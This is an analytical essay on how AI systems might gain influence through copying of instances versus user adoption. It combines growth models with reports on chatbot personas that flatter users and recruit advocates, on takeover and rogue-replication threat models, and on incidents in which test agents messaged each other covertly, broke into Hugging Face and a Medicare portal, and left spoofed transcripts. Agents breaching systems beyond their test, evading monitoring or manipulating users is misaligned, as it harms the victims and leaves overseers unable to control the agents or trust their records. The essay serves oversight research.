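Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success from a record of past ones. After an assistant has written 50 accurate meeting summaries, the rule gives a 98% chance that its next task will go well, but only if that task is like the earlier ones. The summaries are poor evidence about whether the assistant would give honest advice on replacing it with a competitor's product.

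Surveys only partly support the idea that use leads to trust. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About two thirds used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the countries that had also been surveyed in 2022, trust had fallen while use had risen. Even so, two thirds of the employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. Workers in Epoch's survey also used most AI outputs with few or no changes. People can be wary of AI in general and still accept what their own chatbot tells them, and trust in their own chatbot matters more for influence.

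A biased AI adviser may be no worse than the biased human advisers governments have always depended on, as long as the decision maker does most of the thinking and hears from rival advisers. Experts tend to exaggerate the threats in their own field, and politicians have learned to allow for it. The comparison gets weaker when the same assistant summarizes the reports, drafts the replies and decides which of the rival advisers' emails look important, because the person then has little independent evidence for noticing a bias. An assistant can gain this kind of influence without any persuasive skill if it is so good that overruling it usually turns out to be a mistake.

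### People who speak for a persona

The closest observed case of recruitment is the spread of what Adele Lopez calls "spiral personas", after the spirals that recur in their texts. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (September 2025), she set out to learn what chatbots were doing with users who had lost touch with reality. She did all her searching by hand, without AI, in case it sabotaged the results. Few of the cases she found involved psychosis, and many looked harmless, but she thinks most involved a persona that strengthened its user's false beliefs.

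Lopez found almost nothing of this kind from before January 2025, then a few cases, then a surge at the start of April. She suspects that an update to GPT-4o in late March caused the surge. A typical user reported that their ChatGPT had "awakened", in some cases after they had pasted in a text circulating online. They then introduced the persona on forums about AI sentience and gradually stopped posting about their old interests. In June many started a project with the persona, such as a forum, a website or a manifesto. Some wrote manifestos explicitly so that later models would learn from them in training. By July, almost everything that some of these accounts posted was written by an AI.

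The users ranged from grandmothers to successful software developers. The best predictors Lopez found were psychedelic or heavy cannabis use; mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury; and an interest in mysticism.

Nearly every case began with ChatGPT. Lopez found very few cases without it, among them a user who seemed to have talked only to DeepSeek. When users moved a persona to another company's model, the persona had often suggested the move. Lopez also tried a few of the circulating texts on GPT-5 and got a persona of the right kind about half the time.

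Some users campaigned for AI rights, with demands so similar that one published "AI Bill of Rights" covers most of them. Lopez is more comfortable with this advocacy than with the other projects, because it is open and legitimate and usually fits the user's earlier beliefs. She also found the personas involved more honest on average.

These people became full advocates because they believed the persona was conscious, which nobody can check, and not because it had earned their trust through useful work such as fixing spreadsheets. Lopez thinks the personas also flattered them. Many users felt that a new era was beginning and that they were special for seeing it early.

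Lopez's timeline is weak evidence that GPT-4o itself had produced most of the new cases and that R was below one. New cases became rarer in August 2025, around the time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. If R had been well above one, the advocates could have kept the spread going on other models. But GPT-4o came back within days, users may simply have lost interest, and Lopez judged the drop from her own reading.

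Some users were also upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts and assumed theft. Lopez takes this as a sign that the same themes arose independently in many chats. One commenter on her post suggested that the circulating texts carry little information and only trigger a tendency that the models already have. Another had collected similar themes from older models in 2023 and 2024. If they are right, two advocates with the same imagery need not have influenced each other, and tracing the spread by shared symbols would overstate R.

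### Parasites, altruists and a skewed sample

The essay *Persona Parasitology* treats the spreading pattern, rather than the persona, as the parasite and tries to draw predictions from biology. A parasite that needs long contact with its host tends to be mild, because a host who is too ill to meet anyone can't pass it on. Similarly, a persona in a private relationship that lasts for months should leave its user able to function. A pattern that spreads through public posts can do more harm, as long as the user can still post. One that spreads through training data can do the most, because the user only has to upload a text.

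If this is right, distinct variants for the different routes should have appeared within about a year. The essay proposes checking in late 2026. If the phenomenon still looks uniform then, that would, according to the essay, be evidence against strong selection. The essay also predicts that decorative features such as spirals will drift. In August 2026, however, *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) still described the spiral as the central image in communities devoted to AI sentience. This is only slight evidence against the prediction, since the paper cites Lopez for this description and may not rest on newer cases.

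The commenter nostalgebraist rejects the comparison with parasites, arguing that people who believe a persona is a sentient being in trouble will naturally want to help it, which makes their actions misguided altruism. On this view, describing Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them build churches would miss that Christians think it is true. Lopez replied that a parasite is still a parasite even if its host feels happy and generous, and that many of these users are driven by self-importance as well as altruism. Other commenters thought these users were already self-important before they used the chatbot, and that the persona only reinforced it.

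A recruiter's motive doesn't affect the calculation of R, since an altruist's recruits count as much as a deluded person's, but it matters for predicting how R will change. If nostalgebraist is right, advocacy depends on a belief about sentience, and people who stop believing it will stop recruiting, however well the persona writes. I think he has the stronger argument, because a theory that ignores why people pass something on can't be used to predict which persona will spread.

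The bigger weakness of Lopez's study is the sample. She looked for people who post about their personas, which already makes them advocates. The sample leaves out users who met a spiral persona and ended the chat, and those who keep a persona to themselves. *Persona Parasitology* makes a similar point about harmless cases that nobody hears about.

The visible cases were rare. Lopez uses a figure of about 190 million daily ChatGPT users at the time. If a thousand of the accounts she went through belonged to real advocates, that would be one in 190,000 users. The true share must be higher, because one person searching by hand will miss most cases, but nobody knows by how much.

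*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay about how AI systems might win human helpers, draws a much bolder conclusion from the same cases: a much smarter system should be able to recruit huge numbers of people. The essay accepts that adults rarely convert, because they already hold competing beliefs, and that religions have grown mostly in other ways. It reasons, however, that some adults already act for AI personas and make great sacrifices to do so. Its conclusion doesn't follow from a rate of one in 190,000, or even a hundred times that. The people today's personas win over may be unusually receptive, as the essay concedes, and better persuasion may not help much with the rest. A commenter also observed that the young professionals who would be most useful to such a system seem especially resistant to becoming attached to one.

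### What nobody has measured

Nobody has measured a reproduction number for people who advocate for an AI. That would require knowing how many people each advocate reached, how many of those became advocates, and how many would have done so from talking to the chatbot alone. The last number is the hardest to estimate because new advocates have usually encountered both the AI persona and its supporters. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how ideas spread between AI agents in simulations, and found that the risk is limited for now and that a brief warning nearly stops the spread.

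There is also no good evidence that the models intend any of this. Lopez thinks it most likely that the spread is mostly unplanned and that the personas are typically not malicious, though she says many cases look a lot like the deliberate work of an agent, and she takes seriously the possibility that some personas have goals beyond companionship. Users often want an "awakened" AI and show it off when they get one, so many of the same posts would appear even if the chatbot were only playing along. A persona's request for help in spreading is weak evidence of a plan, because a model can write such a request just to stay in character.

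## Which channel grows faster

Copying can continue as long as someone buys more chips, while adoption is limited by the number of people. Copying should therefore lead eventually, but that may take years, and the channel that leads until then could matter more.

A hypothetical AI system starts with 100,000 running instances and 10 million users. If one instance has as much influence as 100 users, copying and adoption begin with equal influence. No study has measured this ratio, and the result depends heavily on it.

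### A four-year comparison

Suppose the number of instances grows 3.4-fold a year, which was Epoch's estimate in May 2026 for the world's capacity to produce tokens. An operator growing at that pace keeps the same share of the world's chips. After t years, its copies have as much influence as

10 million · 3.4^t

users. The number of actual users follows the equation for growth towards a ceiling. The ceiling is 1 billion, a little below ChatGPT's weekly users in late 2026, and the growth rate at the start is close to tenfold a year. The equation then gives

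U(t) = 1 billion / (1 + 99 · 10^(−t))

At the start, for every user there are 99 people who have not yet adopted, and this ratio falls tenfold each year.

| Years | Adoption (million users) | Copying (million user-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 92 | 34 |
| 2 | 502 | 116 |
| 3 | 910 | 393 |
| 4 | 990 | 1,336 |

Adoption is furthest ahead just before the end of the second year, when it has 4.4 times as much influence as copying. Almost half of all possible users have joined by then, and user growth has slowed to 3.4-fold a year, the same rate as copying. Copying overtakes adoption after about 3.75 years, when the system has 9.8 million instances and only 17 million possible users have yet to join.

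The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Copying overtakes after |
|---|---|
| Copies grow 2.25-fold a year | 5.7 years |
| Copies grow 2.6-fold a year | 4.8 years |
| Copies grow 3.4-fold a year (first table) | 3.75 years |
| Copies grow 4-fold a year | 3.3 years |
| Copies grow 13-fold a year | ahead from the start |
| Users start at 5-fold growth instead of 10-fold | 3.5 years |
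| Users start at 3-fold growth | ahead from the start |
| Ceiling of 3 billion users | 4.7 years |

The slowest rate for copies comes from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from the equivalent of 10 million H100s to 100 million by the end of 2027. The rate of 2.6 is the latest measured growth in the combined computing power of all AI chips. OpenAI achieved 4-fold growth in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. The 13-fold rate is for an operator with a flat budget who keeps running a model of the same ability while its price falls, so it doesn't apply to copies of the newest models.

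For those, 2.6 to 4 is the most plausible range, which puts the crossing between 3.3 and 4.8 years. The lower end of the range is safer for a long forecast. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly 11% of the world's total. If its compute kept growing 4-fold a year and the world's 2.6-fold, OpenAI would have all of the world's AI compute after about five years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute is already growing more slowly, at about 3-fold a year.

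The speed of adoption makes surprisingly little difference as long as it is well above that of copying. By the time copying catches up, nearly everyone who will ever join has joined, so the crossing comes when copies reach the ceiling:

t ≈ ln(K / E₀) / ln g

K is the ceiling, E₀ is the copies' initial influence in user-equivalents, and g is their growth factor per year. The growth rate of users doesn't appear in the formula. Halving that rate, from 10-fold to 5-fold, brings the crossing forward by only three months. Doubling the ceiling delays the crossing by one doubling time of the copies, about seven months.

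But if users start at 3-fold growth, adoption never leads. ChatGPT already had 100 million weekly users when it grew at roughly that pace, between late 2023 and late 2025, and it had grown much faster before then. Its later pace may therefore make the first table seem more generous to adoption than it is. A product with 10 million users is earlier on its growth curve, where 10-fold growth is possible for a hit but unlikely for most products.

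### How many users is one instance worth?

The rate of 100 users per instance roughly matches the relative cost of an instance and a user. On 2025 figures, an agent working eight hours a day costs $8 to $80 a day and a ChatGPT user costs about 20 cents, so one agent costs as much as 40 to 400 users. This is a fair rate for an operator dividing a budget, but cost doesn't measure influence.

Measured by output, the number of workers one agent instance equals varies up to a hundredfold depending on the task. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (01.me, 2026) estimates that a running agent produces as much code and text as 10 to 100 people. When it has to click through ordinary desktop software, it is about as fast as one person or slower. On OSWorld, a test of such tasks, the best agent succeeded 72.7% of the time and humans 72.4%, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times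 as many steps. Even where agents produce far more than people, a hundred times as many reports won't change a hundred times as many decisions, because the number of people reading them stays the same.

Influence in the sense used here is about decisions that would otherwise have gone differently. For decisions of equal importance, the exchange rate is

x = (n · v) / (m · w)

where n is the number of decisions an instance handles per day, v the share of them that come out differently because of it, and m and w the same two quantities for a user.

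An agent that settles an insurance claim every ten minutes handles 144 a day. If 5% of those claims end differently than they would have with a human clerk, each instance of the agent changes 7.2 decisions a day. A ChatGPT user sends about five messages a day on Epoch's assumptions. If one message in 50 changes what the user does, that is 0.1 changed decisions a day, so one instance changes as many decisions as 72 users. If one message in five does, it changes as many as about 7 users. The number of messages and the speed of the agent are easy to find out, but estimating the two shares, v and w, requires a comparison with what would have happened without the AI, which hardly anyone makes.

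The exchange rate shifts the crossing as follows, with copies growing 3.4-fold a year.

| One instance counts as | Copying overtakes after | Instances at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 user | 7.5 years | 1 billion |
| 10 users | 5.6 years | 100 million |
| 100 users | 3.75 years | 9.8 million |
| 1,000 users | ahead from the start | |

At one user per instance, copying would need a billion instances to overtake adoption. Li and Bye think the memory shipped through 2027 could hold only 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents, so adoption would lead for the foreseeable future. Above about 440 users per instance, copying leads throughout. Between 100 and 440, copying leads at first, adoption passes it, and copying later retakes the lead.

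A fixed rate is also too simple. The ten-thousandth copy of a model usually adds less influence than the first, because copies share the same mistakes and need coordination. If each doubling of the copies raised their influence by only 60%, 3.4 times as many copies would have only 2.3 times the influence, and copying would overtake adoption after about five and a half years instead of 3.75. Each new user may also add less influence than the last, if the keenest people join first and the last 100 million use AI mainly for simple requests such as recipes.

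Some of the missing data can be collected. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) proposes tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision and what share of major corporate decisions they mostly make. Dividing such figures by the number of agents in those firms would give a first estimate of one instance's influence, at least in dollars. A similar estimate for users would have to start from what people did after a chat, which is much harder to record.

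### How the channels feed each other

The example has so far let copies and users grow independently, but in any real company users bring in money that pays for copies. If one in twelve of the example's 502 million users in the second year pays $20 a month, roughly matching ChatGPT, they bring in $10 billion a year. If the operator keeps 66 cents of each dollar after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, it has $6.6 billion left. That pays for about 760,000 instances of a cheap model running all year at $1 an hour, compared with the 1.16 million instances the example already has. At $50 an hour, the price at which a frontier agent would cover the cost of its hardware, the same money pays for only 15,000.

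This money probably helps make 3.4-fold growth possible, so adding all 760,000 instances on top would count some of them twice. It does mean that a company whose user base stops growing will eventually have trouble buying more chips.

OpenAI's history shows both channels growing together. Its data centers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to company figures reported by Epoch AI. This corresponds to a rise in computing power of about 17-fold in two years. Weekly users grew 8-fold over nearly the same period, so compute per user about doubled. Some of the compute went into training. Investors also paid for much of the expansion, but they did so because they expected future customers, and a company with few users would have found it harder to raise the money.

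Copies can also add users by recruiting them. An instance that works around the clock has time for about 100 conversations of 14 minutes a day, so 100,000 instances could speak with 10 million people daily. Recruitment is limited by the number of people willing to talk, and adding instances doesn't increase that number.

Agents that recruit users would speed up adoption most at the beginning. If they doubled the number of users from 10 to 20 million, adoption would run 3.6 months ahead but still level off at a billion users, and copying would overtake it at nearly the same time. To postpone that, agents would have to raise the ceiling on users, for instance by doing chores for people who have no use for a chatbot. Kulveit and colleagues describe another way the ceiling could rise. When AI systems handle much of entertainment and social life, people who don't use them miss more and more, and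 some who never wanted an AI will start using one.

Influence can also spread through training data, though more slowly. In early 2023 a character calling itself Sydney emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat. It had strong mood swings and was sometimes hostile. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and later models were trained on the text. Kulveit and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, easily falls into similar behavior after a few lines of prompting. A persona that attracts people's attention can therefore end up in every copy of many later models, without anyone paying to run more instances of the original. The harm from Sydney was small, and developers now usually train such behavior out of their products.

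The channels also compete, because serving users and running agents use the same chips. If serving a user takes a hundredth of the compute of running an instance, the system in the example starts out needing enough chips to run 200,000 instances, half of them for users. In the second year it needs enough for 6.2 million, which is 31 times as many. An operator with a constant share of the world's chips would have only about 12 times as many as at the start. Adoption alone would then need more than twice the compute the operator has, so both growth curves in the first table can't be achieved with that share.

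The operator can get around this by buying a larger share of the chips or, more easily, by serving users more cheaply. If the price of a fixed level of ability kept falling 13-fold a year, 502 million users who were content with the original model would need only as much compute as 30,000 instances. If users insist on the newest model, much of that saving disappears.

An operator who can do neither has to choose between one more agent and a hundred more users. If the exchange rate is also 100, so that one agent has as much influence as 100 users, the choice doesn't affect total influence, which depends only on the number of chips. Otherwise, the better choice depends on whether an agent has more influence than the users it displaces. If the claims agent has the influence of 7 users but needs as much computing capacity as 100, serving people adds more influence. Settling this choice would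 be the most useful application of the exchange rate, and the computing capacity needed for each option is already fairly well known.

### When one channel stops

Adding the two channels assumes that each works without the other, which is true of some influence. An agent that trades shares with its owner's money needs no users, and a person can repeat a chatbot's opinion at dinner while no instance is running. But an agent that settles claims needs an insurer's permission, and a user who keeps hitting usage limits needs more compute. For this second kind of influence, it is better to multiply the channels, so that each contributes little without the other.

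The table shows the system's influence after three years, in millions of user-equivalents. The middle row is the square root of the product, which keeps the units the same. The last row is an extreme case in which every 100 users need exactly one instance, so whichever is scarcer, users or instances, determines the total.

| How the channels combine | Both grow | Copies stay at 100,000 | Users stay at 10 million |
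|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1,303 | 920 | 403 |
| Square root of the product | 598 | 95 | 63 |
| Smaller of the two | 393 | 10 | 10 |

If the system's influence is the sum of the two channels, freezing the copies reduces it by less than a third, and freezing the users reduces it by about two thirds. If it is the product, freezing either one reduces it by more than 80%. If one channel fell to zero, the sum would equal the other channel and the product would be zero.

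"Which channel grows faster" also means something different in the sum than in the product. In the sum, the larger channel matters more, while in the product a 10% increase in either channel has the same effect, so it is better to increase whichever one takes fewer resources to raise by 10%. In the extreme case, the leading channel hardly matters. Adoption is ahead for the first 3.75 years, but influence follows copying until then because the extra users are waiting for compute.

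For today's companies, the product is probably closer to the truth, since their agents mostly work for customers and their customers mostly use running models. It can't be exact, because people who miss a discontinued chatbot still vote and complain, which is a kind of influence that remains when the number of instances is zero.

### Could a capable AI run in many places?

Writers on how AI systems could gain influence of their own disagree about which channel matters, and much of their disagreement is about chips. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* assumes that the most capable AI needs so much compute that it can run only in a handful of large data centers. Such a system would be easy to switch off, so people would be both the main obstacle to its goals and the main resource it could win. Openly seizing power would be too risky, but gradually winning support would not. This is the case in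 the table where the copies stay frozen, so adoption grows faster.

The argument also requires a long period in which AI can influence beliefs on a large scale but can't safely seize infrastructure, and it requires one system to be far ahead of all others. The essay gives the second condition only 2 points out of 10 at present. It credits Vladimir Nesov with the objection that if many developers can build an AI able to take power, and there are quicker ways to do it than mass persuasion, one of those systems will probably try a quicker way.

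The worked example supports Nesov. Four months into it, the system has gone from 10 to about 21 million users, and it needs two years to reach 500 million, but rivals are closer behind than that. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI found that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had been four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, according to the June issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI puts the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months. The essay's answer is that the same obstacle could both slow progress and hold back rivals. If longer tasks needed vastly more compute, progress would be slow and only the richest developer could afford the best agent. That is possible, but the four-month gap is evidence against it so far.

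Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But they rent it out to many customers, and each loaded copy of a trained model needs only a few dozen chips, far fewer than a data center holds.

Alvin Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) starts from the opposite assumption. It is a variant of the scenario *AI 2027* in which capable AI systems run on rented computers without human oversight, and most of them try to earn money, largely to pay for more compute. The scenario has about 100,000 instances in November 2026 and about a million in early 2027. Their number doubles in less than two months, far faster than the world's supply of chips grows, so this growth can last only while they use a tiny share of those chips. Copying also has to pay for itself in this scenario, and tests on real work have so far not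 shown that agents can earn a living.

The date for the first figure has passed, and there is no public evidence of a rogue population anywhere near that size. The scenario's author didn't expect the rogue population in his story to grow without limit. When a reader commented that he had underrated how copying and persuasion could help each other, he replied that he had at first expected larger effects, but the AI that most rogue instances run on in his story is so big that at most a few million instances could exist. That is a small fraction of the number Li and Bye consider possible.

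The scenario is mainly about copying, but it also includes a lot of adoption. When there are a million rogue instances, several hundred thousand of them support a movement for AI rights, together with a few million human activists, and polls find that 20% of people want legal rights for AI. A fifth of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, while the million copies count as only 100 million at 100 users per instance. Agreeing with a poll question is much weaker than using or trusting a system, so the comparison understates the copies' relative influence. But it shows how quickly people who share an opinion can outnumber instances, because an opinion can spread without additional chips.

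### Does anyone need to want this?

Both of those accounts involve autonomous AI systems. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, argued that AI could do damage through people's beliefs long before AI systems act on their own. Political campaigns, companies and movements would use ever better software to convince others and to keep their own members convinced. He expected gradual progress and improving defenses, so society's ability to reason together would get somewhat worse but not collapse. He gave a 5% chance that this problem matters more than traditional AI alignment.

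His argument depends on persuasion improving faster than people's resistance to it. He thought small gains would be enough, and gave the example of a tool that makes an idea replicate 10% better. The effect of that improvement depends on the reproduction number. If each advocate recruits 0.6 others, a group that starts with a thousand advocates eventually reaches about 2,900 instead of 2,500. If each recruits 0.95, the improvement raises the reproduction number above one and the idea keeps spreading.

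A year after the essay, Kokotajlo was still unsure whether chatbots would ever become a big deal. That doubt now looks mistaken, because language models have since beaten champion debaters in text chats. His expectation of modest effects has been more accurate, since most of the change in people's opinions was gone within a year.

One of Kokotajlo's commenters raised a problem with using persuasion for an unusual goal. Every side in a conflict can use the same tools, so the ideas people find more attractive will win, and a movement to fill the world with paperclips would lose to almost any other. Kokotajlo agreed. Adoption favors aims that people already like or could come to like, whereas copies will work on whatever their operator tells them to, as long as somebody pays. The growth rates don't reflect this difference.

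Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that doesn't require AI to scheme or persuade, or a single AI system to drive it. In their account, firms adopt AI because competitors do, and because copies are easier to add than trained staff. Workers then lose income and bargaining power. Companies grow richer and use their money to shape policy and public opinion, which makes further adoption easier. Governments that rely on taxes from AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens, as in some oil states today. Copying and adoption are steps in one loop here, and which is faster matters less than whether anything slows the loop down.

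Most of this depends on AI becoming a cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, including decision making and companionship. If AI mostly makes people more productive, they keep their income and influence. In the United States, labor's share of the economy has stayed near 60% for over a century, through the arrival of electricity and computers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines automated narrow tasks, so people could move on to harder ones, which may not be possible if AI can learn those too.

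*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to another assumption, that technological progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The objection is serious for the loop, because each round depends on more chips, more investment and customers with money to spend. Mass unemployment could leave customers with less to spend before AI firms had found other buyers. But an interruption would slow both copying and adoption, so it affects how far the process goes more than which channel grows faster.

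Evidence on substitution is limited so far. Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives and Epoch's tests on real work both suggest that large-scale replacement of workers hadn't started when they were done. Neither shows how firms will behave once an agent can do a whole job for less than the salary.

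## What each channel leaves for observers to see

People outside an AI company have to use traces such as electricity bills, server logs or jumps in the number of users to judge how an AI system is gaining influence. A trace is useful only if a record of it exists and someone looks at that record and can tell which AI system left the trace.

Since all three conditions are necessary, the shares multiply:

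P = r · l · a

Here r is the share of events that leave a record, l the share of those records that someone examines, and a the share of examined records that the examiner can attribute. Suppose websites record 90% of break-ins by AI agents, and their staff examine 10% of those records and can attribute half of the records they examine. The staff then attribute 4.5% of all break-ins. Perfect record keeping would raise this only to 5%, while examining twice as many records would raise it to 9%.

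### Records of copying

More instances need more chips, electricity and money, and the companies that supply these keep records for their own reasons.

| Kind of record | Who holds it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chip makers and their customers | How much compute exists and who bought it |
| Power use | Utilities and data center owners | How much of that compute is running |
| Cloud accounts | Companies that rent out chips | Who rents compute, how much and when |
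| Payments | Banks and payment companies | Who pays for it |
| Network logs | The operator and the sites its agents visit | What the agents did and when |

Outsiders can follow the total amount of compute fairly well. In early November 2026, only five weeks after the third quarter ended, Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom had shipped about 800,000 TPUs, Google's AI chips, during the quarter. Together they had as much compute as 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's figure. Epoch also estimated that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

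Epoch AI's figures on who owns the world's chips cover chips from five manufacturers, and it acknowledges that they miss some owners. A chip's owner may also rent it to somebody else, and only the cloud company knows to whom.

Power use also lets a utility estimate a site's compute, but not how many agents the site is running or what they are working on. The figures for OpenAI at the end of 2025 work out at about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a site drawing 100 megawatts has the equivalent of about 90,000 H100s. But the number of agents those chips can run depends heavily on the model, and the operator may be using the chips for training.

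Network logs are the only records in the table that capture what an individual agent did. Two incidents from the summer of 2026 give an idea of how long it takes to trace an agent's operator from such a log.

### Nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into some of its internal systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. Other AI agents then analyzed more than 17,000 logged events and reconstructed the attack in hours, a task that would usually have taken days.

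When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system was behind it but not which model was involved or whose it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had also notified law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) could still report only that an AI agent had carried out the attack.

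The agents were OpenAI's. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, used a talk the company gave at a security conference to reconstruct how it found out. On 16 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Three days later it connected attacks on its own systems with an internal test of its models' hacking skills. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials it had found in its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realized only then that the attack on Hugging Face was part of the same incident.

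Attribution took nine days from the start of the attack and required two companies to compare private records. Hugging Face's 17,000 events were not enough to identify the operator. If OpenAI hadn't investigated, or hadn't wanted to talk, the public might still know only that some AI agent had done it.

By Willison's timeline, OpenAI had relevant evidence before July, because its agents had been leaving one another messages on an internal server since May, which nobody had intended them to do. On 4 July their activity overloaded the server and caused an outage. OpenAI deleted the messages and fixed the flaw that the agents had exploited, but the agents were communicating again by 8 July, and OpenAI did not identify the attacks on its systems until 19 July. Here the company had the records and could easily have attributed them, so the delay came from a lack of close monitoring.

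Knowing the owner didn't explain how the attack happened. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had been trying to get the answers to a hacking test called ExploitGym, and that it had left off the safeguards it uses for released products because the test was meant to measure hacking skills. OpenAI then let three investigators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spend a total of six days on its premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the investigators found spoofing in 7% of the transcripts they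 examined, so even the operator's own records need checking.

The agent counts are good evidence for the days they cover. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked for a review of only 7 to 13 July. Its agents had been exchanging messages for about two months by then. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the inquiry would have to establish whether the agents tried to deceive people and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior. Outsiders can't learn any of this without deep access to the company.

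Some early attributions were also wrong. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how, on 30 July, Hugging Face corrected its account of the other parties involved. ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's test, and the agents had passed through software that an unknown third party had set up. These errors occurred even though both companies were cooperating and had good reason to get the facts right.

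### Eighty-four days on the Medicare portal

In the other incident, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved files that weren't public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government later released to reconstruct what followed.

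OpenAI had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, at an address for public tip-offs. Staff read the message about a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, took the site offline that evening, and then checked their own logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI had told them.

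*Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (Tom's Hardware) reports the prime minister's complaint that the agency had waited 84 days for the email. OpenAI documented the intrusion after about 55 of those days and told the agency 29 days later.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11 July | 18 June |
| Victim knew of an intrusion | within 5 days | after 85 days |
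| OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | after 9 days | after 55 days at most |
| Victim knew whose agents they were | after about 10 days | after 85 days |

Both victims had logs. Hugging Face was under a large attack, and its systems raised an alarm. The Medicare agent changed little on the server beyond creating a small test file, according to OpenAI's email. The agency first rated the impact as low, and it probably had no reason to check its logs before the email arrived.

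The Medicare case might never have surfaced without the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), begins its account of how the company became aware of the case after that attack. If the attack prompted the company's review, OpenAI found the inconspicuous June intrusion only because of a more conspicuous one in July.

A more recent case was reported faster. Epoch's report on the agents that probed its website in October 2026 came out on 13 November, at most about six weeks after the events. It linked the agents to a company called Trajectory Labs and a safety test.

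None of these cases is copying in the strict sense. In the Hugging Face attack, for instance, OpenAI had started all 1,200 agents itself, and only their actions were unexpected. The incidents show how long it takes to connect an agent's actions with its operator, which is only one part of noticing that a system is running more copies than its operator intended. Records of compute, accounts and payments would matter more for the other parts, and no public case shows how fast anyone would act on them.

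### Adoption leaves its traces in public

Surveys can show that people are using AI more, without access to companies' logs. Edelman (2026), in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, a rate of doubling every four months. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* reports that the share who use AI to write at least once a week rose from 12% to 17% over the year to the summer of 2026, a rate of doubling every two years. Both surveys measure adoption, but the growth rate they find depends heavily on what the pollster asks about.

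Australia is a good comparison with the Medicare case. OpenAI (2025) announced a national program there in December 2025, with local partners, to build AI infrastructure and train Australians. When OpenAI opened its first Australian office, Mediaweek's *OpenAI expands to Sydney despite company's 'code red' call* reported that ChatGPT's weekly users in Australia had more than doubled in a year. The government could follow this growth in the press, but it learned of the break-in only from OpenAI's email.

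A yearly total of users doesn't show why they came. The product may have improved, OpenAI may have advertised more, or friends may have recommended it.

### Text and images

Researchers can also look for signs of AI in what people publish. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Pew Research Center ran almost half a million English-language webpages through an AI-text detector. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did more than a third of pages published after ChatGPT came out.

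Pew's older samples help to estimate how often the detector mistakes human writing for AI writing. In January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, it flagged 1.09% of pages on .com sites, nearly all of which people must have written. Five years later it flagged 9.35%. If it still misjudges human writing about as often, roughly one in nine of the .com pages flagged in the later sample is a false alarm. On government sites the share rose from 0.41% to 0.76%, but the later figure is five pages out of 669, so the rise could easily be chance.

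Pew's result is therefore solid evidence about the commercial web as a whole but weak evidence about any single page. It also doesn't separate text that an AI wrote from text that a person wrote and an AI edited. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* (2026) notes other estimates of up to half of newly published articles. All of them rely at least partly on versions of the same detector, Pangram, so they are less independent than they look.

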